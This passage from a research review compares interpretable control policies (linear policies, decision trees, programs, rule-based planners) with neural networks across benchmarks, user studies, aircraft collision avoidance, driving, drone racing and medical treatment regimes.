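| Mountain Car | discrete | −99 | −111 |
| Acrobot | discrete | −63 | −80 |
| Pusher2D | continuous | −87 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | continuous | −780 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | continuous | −657 | 220 |

On the discrete tasks, the programs match the network on CartPole, come close on DoorKey, where an agent must fetch a key to open a door, and score lower on the other three. The lander score is still far above the −57 that SYMPOL's axis-aligned trees averaged on a discrete version of the same task, so a readable policy can do much better there than those trees did.

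The programs outperformed the network on all three continuous tasks in the table, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that standard PPO is known to struggle with these tasks. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, the network's results had a standard deviation of 759 over the three runs. These wins therefore don't show that the programs can match the best networks.

The same researchers obtained a more informative comparison on factory scheduling, a discrete problem. In *job-shop scheduling*, each job must visit several machines in a set order, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) introduces ProRL, which learns a short program that chooses among five established rules, such as "do the shortest operation first". The program chooses a rule by testing five measures of the factory's state, such as the share of machines that are free. ProRL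 tries small changes to the program's structure and tunes the weights for each version.

ProRL beat a network that chose among the same five rules on all 16 groups of benchmark problems. In the group with 100 jobs and 20 machines, its schedules averaged 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for the network. Hu and colleagues think the network did worse because it received a reward only when the whole schedule was finished. More specialised neural methods did better than that network, and at least one of them beat ProRL on 13 of the 16 groups. ProRL trained separately on each problem, with up to 10,000 trial schedules, so these scores measure how well it can search for a schedule but not how well one program would handle new orders.

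### How much of the performance comes from the designer?

A readable policy needs variables and operations that mean something to people, and someone has to choose them. Verma and colleagues measured the effect of their choices by removing parts of the racing method:

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
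| Without a teacher network | 2:07.09 | no program in 12 hours |
| Without the sketch | no program in 12 hours | no program in 12 hours |

The if-statements saved almost no time on the easier track and about six seconds on Aalborg. Without them, each action comes from a single PID controller, which is a weighted sum of recent sensor readings and a constant. Most of the performance therefore came from a type of linear formula that engineers already knew was suitable for control. The search still had to find the right sensors and weights, but without the sketch it found no program that could finish a lap.

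In scheduling, the learned program added more to what the designers supplied. On the largest problems, the best single rule gave schedules 8.3% longer than the best known ones, and ProRL reduced this gap to 1.0% by switching between rules. In Karel, much of the programs' apparent advantage came from the choice of inputs, since a network with similar inputs transferred as well or better on every task.

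Linear policies rely least on this kind of knowledge, because they receive every state variable and need no vocabulary of operations. They also have the strongest evidence of parity on continuous control of simulated bodies, at least on Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d and against the networks of 2018. The evidence for equations comes from averages over eight benchmarks, and programs match networks most clearly on CartPole, a discrete task. None of these forms has matched the best networks on HalfCheetah, and the racing programs took 13% to 45% longer per lap, even with an engineer's sketch to guide them.

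## Can people read these policies, and what does readability cost?

Linear policies matched 2018 neural networks on Hopper and Walker2d, but that helps the case for interpretable models only if people can read the policies. Reading a policy means different things for different purposes. A crash investigator wants to trace one decision, such as why the engine fired at a particular moment. An official approving a lander wants to understand the whole policy, including branches that no test flight has reached. Either might also want to predict what the lander will do over a complete flight.

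Policies rank differently depending on which of these purposes they serve. The table below covers five policies for the continuous lander. Its figures assume balanced trees and count three parameters for each test, as Paleja and colleagues do.

| Policy for the lander | Numbers used in one decision | Numbers in the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-leaf tree, fixed actions | 17 | 157 |
| Linear policy | 18 | 18 |
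| 8-leaf tree, full formulas | 27 | 165 |
| 1,024-leaf tree, fixed actions | 32 | 5,117 |
| Smallest network | 110 | 110 |

The network takes the most work to follow for one decision, yet it contains fewer numbers than any of the trees.

Neither count measures how well a reader can predict a flight. A 20-second landing takes 1,000 decisions, or 5,000 comparisons in a 32-leaf tree. The reader would also have to calculate each new state, which depends on details the tree does not describe, such as the craft's weight and engines. For example, a reader of the hand-written four-leaf tree can't tell that its tilt corrections will overshoot without knowing that a craft keeps rotating after its boosters stop.

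### What happened when people tried

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for CartPole: a hardened decision tree, a decision list (the same form as Rudin's three-rule model of rearrest), and a simplified neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what it would do in five states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished the tasks faster with them (p < 0.0001 in each case). The tree got the highest ratings, and participants were fastest with the list. Silva and colleagues did not report how many predictions were right.

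The researchers in this study had replaced the network's weights with simple on-off values to spare participants the arithmetic. When participants saw the original network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. But even the original was a linear policy, because it had no hidden layer or nonlinear functions and computed only weighted sums. The study is therefore evidence that people find weighted sums tiresome, which counts against linear policies and trees with formulas as well as networks.

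The comparison also did not separate readability from performance. The tree that people read scored almost the maximum of 500 on CartPole, but the list scored only 414.4. The original network scored 500, but the researchers gave no score for the simplified version.

Paleja and colleagues ran a larger study of driving policies with 34 participants. Each participant worked with a tree that had formulas in its leaves, a tree of the same kind written out as paragraphs, and a neural network. For each model, participants calculated the acceleration and lane change in three traffic situations.

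People calculated the tree's actions more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraphs than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The results were similar for two driving tasks, the Multi-Lane Ring and a simulated stretch of motorway. The tree and the paragraphs did not differ significantly on any measure, so drawing the policy as a diagram seems to have made little difference.

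Two other results are less encouraging. People did not improve with practice, and were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt with a model. Paleja and colleagues suggest that participants got tired, or that the first questions were easier. Showing people a picture of the traffic didn't help either, and accuracy was slightly lower with it. Since a picture should help someone who is thinking about driving, participants may have been treating the task as arithmetic, which they could do without understanding how the car would behave.

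Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace a decision tree that plays the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, and measured their accuracy, response time and trust. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one example, the tree picks action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can trace this perfectly without knowing whether the policy is fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet, and participants in the study almost certainly did so. Qian and colleagues recognise the problem and leave giving the features a meaning to future work. They also note that it doesn't arise on the lander, where the variables are physical quantities such as velocity and angle.

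### Could a reader find a dangerous fault?

None of these researchers asked participants to find a mistake in a policy, although that is a large part of a safety inspector's job. A person can trace every branch of the four-leaf lander tree correctly and never notice that it doesn't test the lander's spin.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers routinely evaluate explanations without consulting people. When researchers do consult people, they often ask how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. The answers show people's opinions but not whether an explanation helps with a given problem. Gyevnar and Towers recommend using tasks with observable results, such as debugging.

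A more direct test is to break an agent on purpose and see whether an explanation helps someone repair it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark of this kind. One planned fault makes an agent care too little about future rewards. Another makes a temperature sensor in a data centre read 5°C too high. The benchmark scores each repair as

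(P_repaired − P_broken) ÷ (P_clean − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. Suppose a cooling agent scores 100 when it works properly, 40 with the fault and 85 after the repair. The repair then earns 45/60, or 0.75. An explanation gets credit only for the improvement over a repair attempted without it.

Rachum and colleagues have published a design but no results so far. They predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They plan to have a language model make the repairs because that is much cheaper than recruiting people. They also plan to test decision trees and programs only as explanations of a neural network, so even a good result would not show how easily someone could repair a tree that is itself the controller.

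Most of the reviewed fault-finding experiments involve black boxes. In one, Olson and colleagues hid the position of the player's ship from a network that played *Space Invaders*. They showed non-experts altered game states in which the network would have acted differently, and the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. People can evidently find some faults in a network without reading it, which weakens the argument that inspection requires a readable policy. But the experiment tested only one planted fault in a game and did not compare the network with a readable policy.

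Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the readable rules that ORCAID extracts to look for weaknesses in the original networks. Their program takes a rule, mirrors it (so that a response to leaning left becomes a response to leaning right), and lets the mirrored rule override the network. If the return rises, the network was handling that situation badly. On HalfCheetah, the program found an improvement 14% of the time, and the best one raised the return by 2.9%. Rules from an ordinary decision tree did about as well, yielding an improvement 19% of the time and a best gain of 2.6%. The rules evidently help locate the network's faults, but a computer found those faults by trying random mirrorings, so we don't know whether a person reading the rules would have noticed them.

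No one appears to have tested whether people find more planted faults in a readable control policy than in a neural network that performs equally well. Such a test would provide the most relevant evidence for high-stakes control.

### Scoring 40,000 policies without readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues designed their 2025 benchmark to avoid them. Its roughly 40,000 distilled policies are linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. About 35,000 are for classic control tasks such as CartPole and the lander, another 5,000 are for simulated bodies, and 400 are for Atari games.

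The benchmark uses two measures in place of human readers. It uses the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following a decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

To make the measures comparable, Kohler and colleagues first rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. They call this *unfolding*. Without it, policies of the same class got nearly identical scores even when one had many more parameters than another. In plainer notation, one unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car is:

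```
left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
coast = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
choose the action with the largest result
```

At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, with a velocity of 0.03, the three results are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the car accelerates to the right. At a velocity of −0.03, it accelerates to the left. The policy roughly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, but a reader has to try several states to discover that. By either measure, this is a very readable program.

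Kohler and colleagues found that trees looked more readable than networks when they measured running time, but that networks could look more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when they measured size. The lander table shows the same reversal.

No class of policy gave the best balance of readability and return on every task. A small neural network did best on the lander task, and a tree did best on the Atari game *Pong*, whichever measure the researchers used. Some fairly readable policies also solved HalfCheetah, though the threshold for solving it was well below what networks achieve.

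More readable policies sometimes earned higher returns. On the lander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing return. On *Pong*, Kohler and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a minimum level of interpretability to solve the game, perhaps because simpler policies generalise better. This result applies to policies that learned by copying a teacher network, where a simple form may well protect against overfitting. It can't be true of networks in general, because the benchmark's threshold for solving an Atari game is the human score or the teacher's score, whichever is lower, so the teacher network solves *Pong* by definition.

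No policy in the benchmark solved *Seaquest*, an Atari game with 180 state variables and 18 actions. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that readable policies are hard to find when there are many variables. Across all their tasks, the number of state variables was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to run. But the small neural networks failed on *Seaquest* too, so this result doesn't show a difference between trees and networks. All the policies were also copies, and the researchers trained relatively few for Atari games, so a compact policy for *Seaquest* may exist that this procedure didn't find.

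### What running time and size leave out

A computer's running time understates how much harder formulas are for people than tests that compare two numbers. A processor multiplies two numbers almost as quickly as it compares them. A person can see at once that −0.45 is below −0.30, but needs pencil and paper to multiply −30.830 by 0.03.

Size in bytes can even be a misleading measure of readability. Renaming a variable from `s[1]` to `vertical_velocity` makes a program longer, so it scores worse, although it has become easier to understand. The *Ms. Pac-Man* tree would score well despite its unnamed features. Size also includes parts of a policy that don't matter. Silva and colleagues printed a decision list for the lander in which many of the rules can never apply because earlier rules cover every case, and a careful reader would have to work that out.

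Kohler and colleagues defend their two measures, running time and model size, by comparing them with earlier findings. User studies of classification models had found trees easier to understand than models made of equations, and running time gives the same ranking. Size sometimes gives the opposite ranking, which they treat as consistent with Lipton's point that a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact network. This wasn't a demanding test, since both measures could count as confirmed even when they gave opposite rankings.

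Verification software also took exponentially longer to check networks that scored as less readable. A typical check is whether the lander could ever thrust towards the ground when already close to it. This result is useful if a computer will do the checking, but it is weak evidence about human readers, because verification time and running time both depend on how much computation a network contains.

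Other researchers have used language models as substitute readers. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, have one model describe a program in ordinary language and another rebuild the program from the description. The closer the rebuilt program is to the original, the higher the score. They tested the method on deliberately scrambled programs, which they assumed were harder to interpret, and these scored lower. Telling scrambled code from clean code is much easier than deciding whether a 32-leaf tree is more readable than two linear formulas.

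Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to rate policies from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, then choose the more interpretable one. The models chose ORCAID's rules over ordinary decision trees on seven of the nine tasks and split evenly on the other two. This seems to contradict the user studies, since ORCAID uses slanted tests and formulas. But the ordinary trees were usually far larger, so the models may have been responding to size. Arithmetic may also be less of an obstacle for language models than for people.

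Rachum and colleagues warn that language models read structured text differently than people read diagrams, so an explanation that helps a model may not help a person. They plan to compare their language model's verdicts with those of about a dozen experienced programmers. Until then, they regard their benchmark as a filter, not a replacement for people.

### How the limit decides the result

Whether an interpretable policy matches a black box therefore depends on how large the policy is allowed to be, and on what kind of reading the size limit is meant to make possible. The lander is an example of how much these choices can matter.

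Suppose an inspector accepts any policy that uses at most 20 numbers per decision. The 32-leaf tree with fixed actions qualifies, but it earns only 64% of the largest network's return. If the inspector raises the limit to 30, the eight-leaf tree with full formulas also qualifies, and it matches the largest network's return. An inspector who wants to read the whole policy and limits it to 150 numbers would reject both trees and accept the 110-parameter network, although the user studies suggest that people would find that network the hardest of the three to work through.

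Paleja and colleagues say they don't know how a tree's depth and the length of its formulas combine to affect interpretability, so there is no agreed point at which to limit them. The user studies tested people only on following a single decision, so they support limits only on the effort that takes. They don't show that people can predict how a policy will behave over an episode, even when the tree is small. No one has tested whether people can do either with the linear policies that did so well on Hopper and Walker2d.

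## What do aircraft, driving and medical treatment show?

Mistakes in controlling aircraft, cars and fast drones, or in treating patients, can do real harm, unlike mistakes in simulated tasks such as Hopper and the lander. Researchers have built both readable and black-box policies for all of these real-world uses. The readable policy is often a table of scores, a set of driving rules, or a program that plans ahead towards a stated goal, and seldom a small tree.

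### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried it in a successful flight test in 2014. About once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It bases the choice on seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

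The designers modelled how encounters develop and set penalties for collisions and for disruptive alerts. A computer then scored every advisory in every state by *dynamic programming*. In outline, it repeats the calculation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

until the scores settle. Here r is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty, P is the probability that advisory a leads from state s to state s′, and the maximum is over the next advisory a′. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

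The resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180, but it still has 120 million states with five scores each and needs more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics can hold roughly 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) tried several ways to shrink the thinned table. A linear formula was useless because its typical error was about as large as the standard deviation of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, compared with 2.02% for a 2.4-megabyte neural network.

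The network was clearly better at compression, but neither competitor was readable. If each number takes four bytes, even a 2.56-megabyte tree has about 70,000 leaves. Nobody could read the original table either, although anyone can look up a single entry. People can, however, read the model of encounters and the list of penalties that produced the table.

Julian and colleagues also didn't report how the trees performed in simulated encounters. They tested the network in 1.5 million encounters, and it had 127 near mid-air collisions per million, compared with 155 for the table it was copying. The table treats each state as the nearest point on a grid, whereas the network's output varies smoothly between points. Since disagreeing with the table can be an improvement, the trees' 6% disagreement doesn't show how safe they would have been in flight.

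### Repairing the networks

The first network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to vertical conflict. They also updated the table to reduce *split* alerts, in which the system announces that the conflict is over and then warns again. The table below gives results from 10 million simulated encounters.

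| System | Near mid-air collisions per million | Alerts | Reversed turns | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated score table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 185 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 156 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After training with the designers' adjustments | 145 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first version of the network allowed about 25% more near-collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues plotted the network's scores next to the table's and found a band of states where a penalty made the scores drop abruptly. Networks are poor at copying sudden changes, so they removed the penalty from the training data and applied it separately afterwards.

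The second problem was that the networks were hard to adjust. Designers tune ACAS Xu by lowering certain scores, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. These changes altered the table's advisories as intended but had much less effect on the networks, because their training had exaggerated the difference between the best advisory and the rest. Training the networks with the adjustments already included mostly solved the problem.

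The final networks and the table differed by about 21 near-collisions in 10 million encounters, which is well within chance, so this test gives no evidence that either is safer. Julian and colleagues could find the earlier faults because they could compare the networks with a table of correct scores, which most inspectors don't have.

They called the use of neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics "unprecedented" and suggested mathematical verification as a way to approve such networks. For example, a verifier can try to prove that a network always issues an alert when another aircraft is close. The ACAS Xu networks have since become a test case for verification methods, including the one in *MUC-G4* (2025).

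### Exact trees for controllers with room to choose

Trees can do much better than they did on ACAS Xu when a state has several acceptable actions. In *dtControl*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) started with controllers that other software had computed and proved correct. Many of these are *permissive*, meaning they list, for each state, every action that meets the specification. A tree needs to keep only one of those actions per state.

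Their method chooses the actions while it builds the tree. Suppose one state allows accelerating or coasting, a second allows only coasting, and a third allows coasting or braking. Coasting is allowed in all three, so the method assigns it to all of them in a single leaf. If no action is allowed in every state in a group, the method splits the group and tries again.

The next table compares an ordinary axis-aligned tree that preserves every permitted action with the smallest tree that keeps one action per state.

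| Controller | States in the original table | Leaves, all actions kept | Leaves, one action kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Cart and pole | 271 | 127 | 6 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 80 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 12,611 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | no choice available |

The heating controller reduces to two thermostats. One heater comes on when the second room is at or below 20.625 degrees, and the other comes on when the fifth room is at or below that temperature. A reader can see at once that the building needs two temperature sensors instead of ten.

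The cruise-control tree helped Ashok and colleagues find a bug in the model of the system. They noticed that the tree slowed the car down when the car ahead was far away, and traced this behavior to the bug. This is only one anecdote, but the user studies of readable policies never tested for this kind of discovery.

These trees perform as well as the original controllers in the sense that they meet the same specification. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) explains that the algorithm represents a controller, or a safe subset of it, exactly rather than generalising from examples, as trees in machine learning usually do. The guarantee covers only the specification, so a four-leaf heating controller keeps the rooms within the permitted range but may use more energy than another safe controller.

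Small trees exist here because many policies are good enough, which is much the same reason Semenova and colleagues expected simple models in prediction. The aircraft controller, which is unrelated to ACAS Xu, allows only one action per state, and its tree has 407,523 leaves even with slanted tests. Julian and colleagues mention that the two best advisories in ACAS Xu often have similar scores. A tree that could choose either one might be much smaller than theirs, but no one appears to have tried this.

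### Driving by rules

nuPlan is a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. It is a much broader test than the driving tasks on which ICCTs did well. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds and earns a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping a safe distance. Causing a collision usually reduces the score to zero. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car being tested.

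Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, began with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old for following the car ahead. It sets

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²],

where v is the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the desired gap. An engineer chooses the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. With a = 1 and δ = 4, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 15, a desired gap of 10 metres and an actual gap of 20 accelerates at about 0.55 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to 8 metres, the result is about −0.76, and the car brakes.

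Their planner, PDM-Closed, adds a short look ahead:

1. It finds a route through the lanes and takes the line down the middle.
2. It assumes that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction.
3. It applies IDM with five target speeds, on the centre line and one metre to either side, which gives 15 possible paths.
4. It simulates four seconds of each path and scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort.
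5. It follows the path with the best score, or makes an emergency stop if that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic. The best learned planner tested, PlanCNN, scored 73 and 72, lower than even plain IDM, which scored 76 and 77.

The learned planners were much better at predicting where the human driver had gone. A small network called PDM-Open scored 86 for prediction but only about 50 for driving, because its errors accumulated until the car left the road. PDM-Closed scored 42 for prediction but drove better, so a researcher who compared the two only on recorded data would have picked the wrong one.

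The planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, against 24 other teams, was a hybrid of rules and a neural network. Dauner and colleagues added the network because the challenge also rewarded prediction, and it adjusted the planned path beyond the first two seconds. The simulator's steering and speed control used only those first two seconds, so the rules alone determined how the car drove.

### Why the rules did so well

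The nuPlan benchmark somewhat favoured PDM-Closed. The planner's scoring formula closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to grade planners, so it could search directly for paths that would score well. The reactive traffic also follows IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that this may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage.

The scores also don't measure driving quality very precisely. With reactive traffic, the recorded human drives scored 80, 12 points below PDM-Closed. This is weak evidence that PDM-Closed drives better than people, because the surrounding cars no longer behave as they did when the humans made their decisions.

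Most of these scenarios also seem to require little foresight. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that giving PDM-Closed perfect knowledge of where other road users would go raised its score with replayed traffic from 92.8 to only 93.8. A learned model of other drivers could therefore add very little to this planner on Val14.

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that their planner can't change lanes and relies on detailed maps and perfect perception. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares it with newer planners on Val14 and on interPlan, a benchmark of unusual scenes in which vehicles interact a lot.

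| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with rules added | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | combines PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

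Learned planners have closed most of the gap since 2023. GIGAFLOW, trained by reinforcement learning, beats PDM-Closed by 1.7 points in reactive traffic, though it is a closed-source system with one reported score here. *MDG* (2025), another learned planner, scores slightly lower than PDM-Closed. On interPlan, PDM-Closed outscores the two purely learned planners that have reported scores, but all three do badly.

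The most recent results are mixed too. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports an average of 85.6 over six nuPlan tests for its learned planner, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed, but the results differ between replayed and reactive traffic. On a set of difficult scenarios with replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores only 65.1, while the older Diffusion Planner scores 76.0. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed still beats the new planner, by less than a point on those difficult scenarios and by about five points on Val14.

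That lead may come from how the simulated traffic behaves. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with more realistic ones and found that the advantages of the rule-based planners did not carry over. Which type of planner drives better therefore depends on how other drivers behave, and researchers don't yet have a simulation of other drivers that can settle the comparison.

### Letting rules choose between planners

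Mosaic, which has the highest scores in the table, uses readable rules to choose between a rule-based and a learned planner. It first rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds. It then scores the remaining paths with a formula that multiplies several safety checks by a weighted average:

(5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 14.

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two paths get full marks on every safety check. A cautious path with 0.8 for progress and 1 for both time to collision and comfort gets 0.93 overall. A faster path with 1 for progress, 0.6 for time to collision and 1 for comfort gets 0.80, so Mosaic follows the cautious path. If Mosaic rejects both planners' paths, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

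Each planner by itself caused 25 collisions on the benchmark, and Mosaic caused 16. With so few collisions, the difference could be due to chance. Mosaic also brakes about twice as hard in an emergency as the original planners do. An inspector can see which path Mosaic chose and why it scored best, but not why the learned planner generated it.

### Racing drones

The clearest win for a neural network is in drone racing. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a network with two forms of *optimal control*, in which a program uses equations of the drone's motion to calculate the best commands.

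The first method, trajectory tracking, calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours. During the flight, it repeatedly calculates commands for a short stretch ahead to keep the drone close to that plan. The second, contouring control, follows a path without a fixed timetable and balances speed against staying close to the path.

The network takes in 36 numbers, which describe the drone's velocity and orientation and the corners of the next two gates. A hundred times a second, it sets the thrust and three rates of rotation. It has two layers of 256 units and about 76,000 parameters. Ignoring a small penalty for rotating fast and special rewards for crashing or finishing, it trained on the reward

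distance to the next gate before the step − distance after the step.

All three controllers relied on the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in simulation with that model, in a more realistic simulator and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful attempts.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
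| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Optimal control was fastest when its equations were nearly right, but it failed when they weren't. The fastest possible flight uses all of the drone's power, leaving none to correct a deviation. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

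Flying more slowly can make the optimal controllers reliable. In earlier work on the same track, trajectory tracking with limited thrust succeeded every time with a lap of 6.12 seconds, and an expert tuned contouring control to fly robustly in 5.8 seconds. The network's laps were 8% to 13% shorter, but it failed in 15% of the real attempts. The network is clearly better for a race, but the slower controller that never failed might be better for a delivery near people.

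On a more powerful drone, the network completed all 15 test laps and beat three champion human pilots. Cameras around the arena measured its position almost perfectly, and it reacted with less delay than the humans. Its lead over other controllers also seems to extend beyond this track. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a review of work on racing and drifting, concludes that reinforcement learning has overtaken optimal control for vehicles at the limit of their handling.

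### Was it the network or the goal?

Song and colleagues considered two explanations. Reinforcement learning might be better at optimising a given goal, or it might be able to optimise a better goal.

To test the first explanation, they trained a network to track the same precomputed flight as the optimal controller. The network tracked it less accurately, and both controllers failed in the realistic simulator. They then trained one network to track the flight and another to make progress towards the gates, keeping the simulated drone unchanged during training. Only the second network passed every gate in the realistic simulator. They conclude that the advantage came from the goal the network was trained on.

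The explanation doesn't require a neural network. A readable policy, such as an ICCT or a linear policy, can also train directly on progress towards the gates. Song and colleagues did not test one, so their result doesn't show whether 76,000 parameters are necessary.

It also identifies a case in which readability had a drawback. Engineers usually divide such a task into planning a path and following it. Song and colleagues say engineers do this largely because people can interpret the output of each part. But the division forces the controller to keep to a plan even when it has become impossible to follow.

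### Does optimal control count as interpretable?

Contouring control fails Lipton's test of simulatability because it solves an optimisation problem at every step, which no one could do by hand. PDM-Closed also fails, since simulating 15 paths for four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second takes 600 steps for a single decision.

People can still read much of an optimal controller. Its goal, the equations of motion and the limits on the controls may fit on a page, and an inspector can look at a planned path before the vehicle follows it. A network trained by reinforcement learning also has a readable goal, but it uses that goal only during training, so in an unfamiliar state it may do something that doesn't serve the goal. An optimal controller uses its goal to choose every action, so a person can ask whether an action was the best one according to the stated equations.

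The drone experiments show the limits of this kind of readability. Anyone could have inspected the trajectory tracker's plan before launch and seen a fast lap through every gate. But the plan was wrong because the equations left out effects such as changes in battery voltage, and checking only the goal would not have revealed the omission.

It seems reasonable to call these controllers interpretable in their goals and plans, but not in the calculation that produces each action. The same is true of ACAS Xu, which has a short list of penalties but 600 million scores. Counting such systems as interpretable makes the evidence for interpretable control in driving much stronger. By Lipton's stricter test, PDM-Closed shows only that a planner without a neural network can compete.

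### Treatment policies and past records

A treatment policy maps a patient's condition and history to the next drug or dose. *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, 2016) expresses such policies as short lists of if-then rules that fit in a paragraph or a flowchart. *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Regimes for Treatment Recommendation* (2016) also learns readable policies and accounts for the costs of treatments and of the tests needed to choose them.

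In *Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes*, Parikh, Lanners, Rudin and colleagues (2023) studied the records of 995 patients with seizure-like brain activity. Their method matches each patient with others who have similar medical histories and drug responses, then builds a treatment policy by interpolating between the matched cases. A doctor can check a recommendation by looking at the matched patients, rather than by tracing a path through a decision tree.

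Parikh and colleagues claim that their method performs as well as black boxes. They tested it in simulations, where researchers know what every treatment would do because they wrote the equations. For real patients, nobody can measure how well their method or a black box performs from past records alone.

The records show only what happened after the treatment each patient received. If a policy recommends a high dose for a patient who received a low one, no record shows how that patient would have fared on the high dose. By contrast, researchers can check a prediction of rearrest, such as a COMPAS score, against what a released person went on to do.

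Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing outcomes from other patients. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded symptoms. Doctors gave 20 of them a high dose, and 12 recovered. They gave the other 80 a low dose, and 40 recovered. The estimated recovery rate is 60% for a high-dose policy and 50% for a low-dose policy, but the difference has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

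Even this uncertain comparison depends on two assumptions. *Ignorability* means that the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked stronger but didn't record how strong they looked, the high dose will seem better than it is. *Positivity* means that similar patients had some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors never gave a high dose to patients with kidney failure, the records contain no evidence about what it would do to them.

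The problem grows when a policy makes several decisions in a row. If doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time, independently at each step, the share of patients whose treatment matches it for all ten steps is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, which is about 28 of 995 patients. Two policies that differ in their recommendations will also be judged on different small groups of patients.

A statistical model can estimate the missing outcomes, but a policy's score then depends on that model. A flexible black-box policy may score well by recommending treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. A readable policy can benefit from the same errors, but a doctor is more likely to notice a rule that makes no medical sense.

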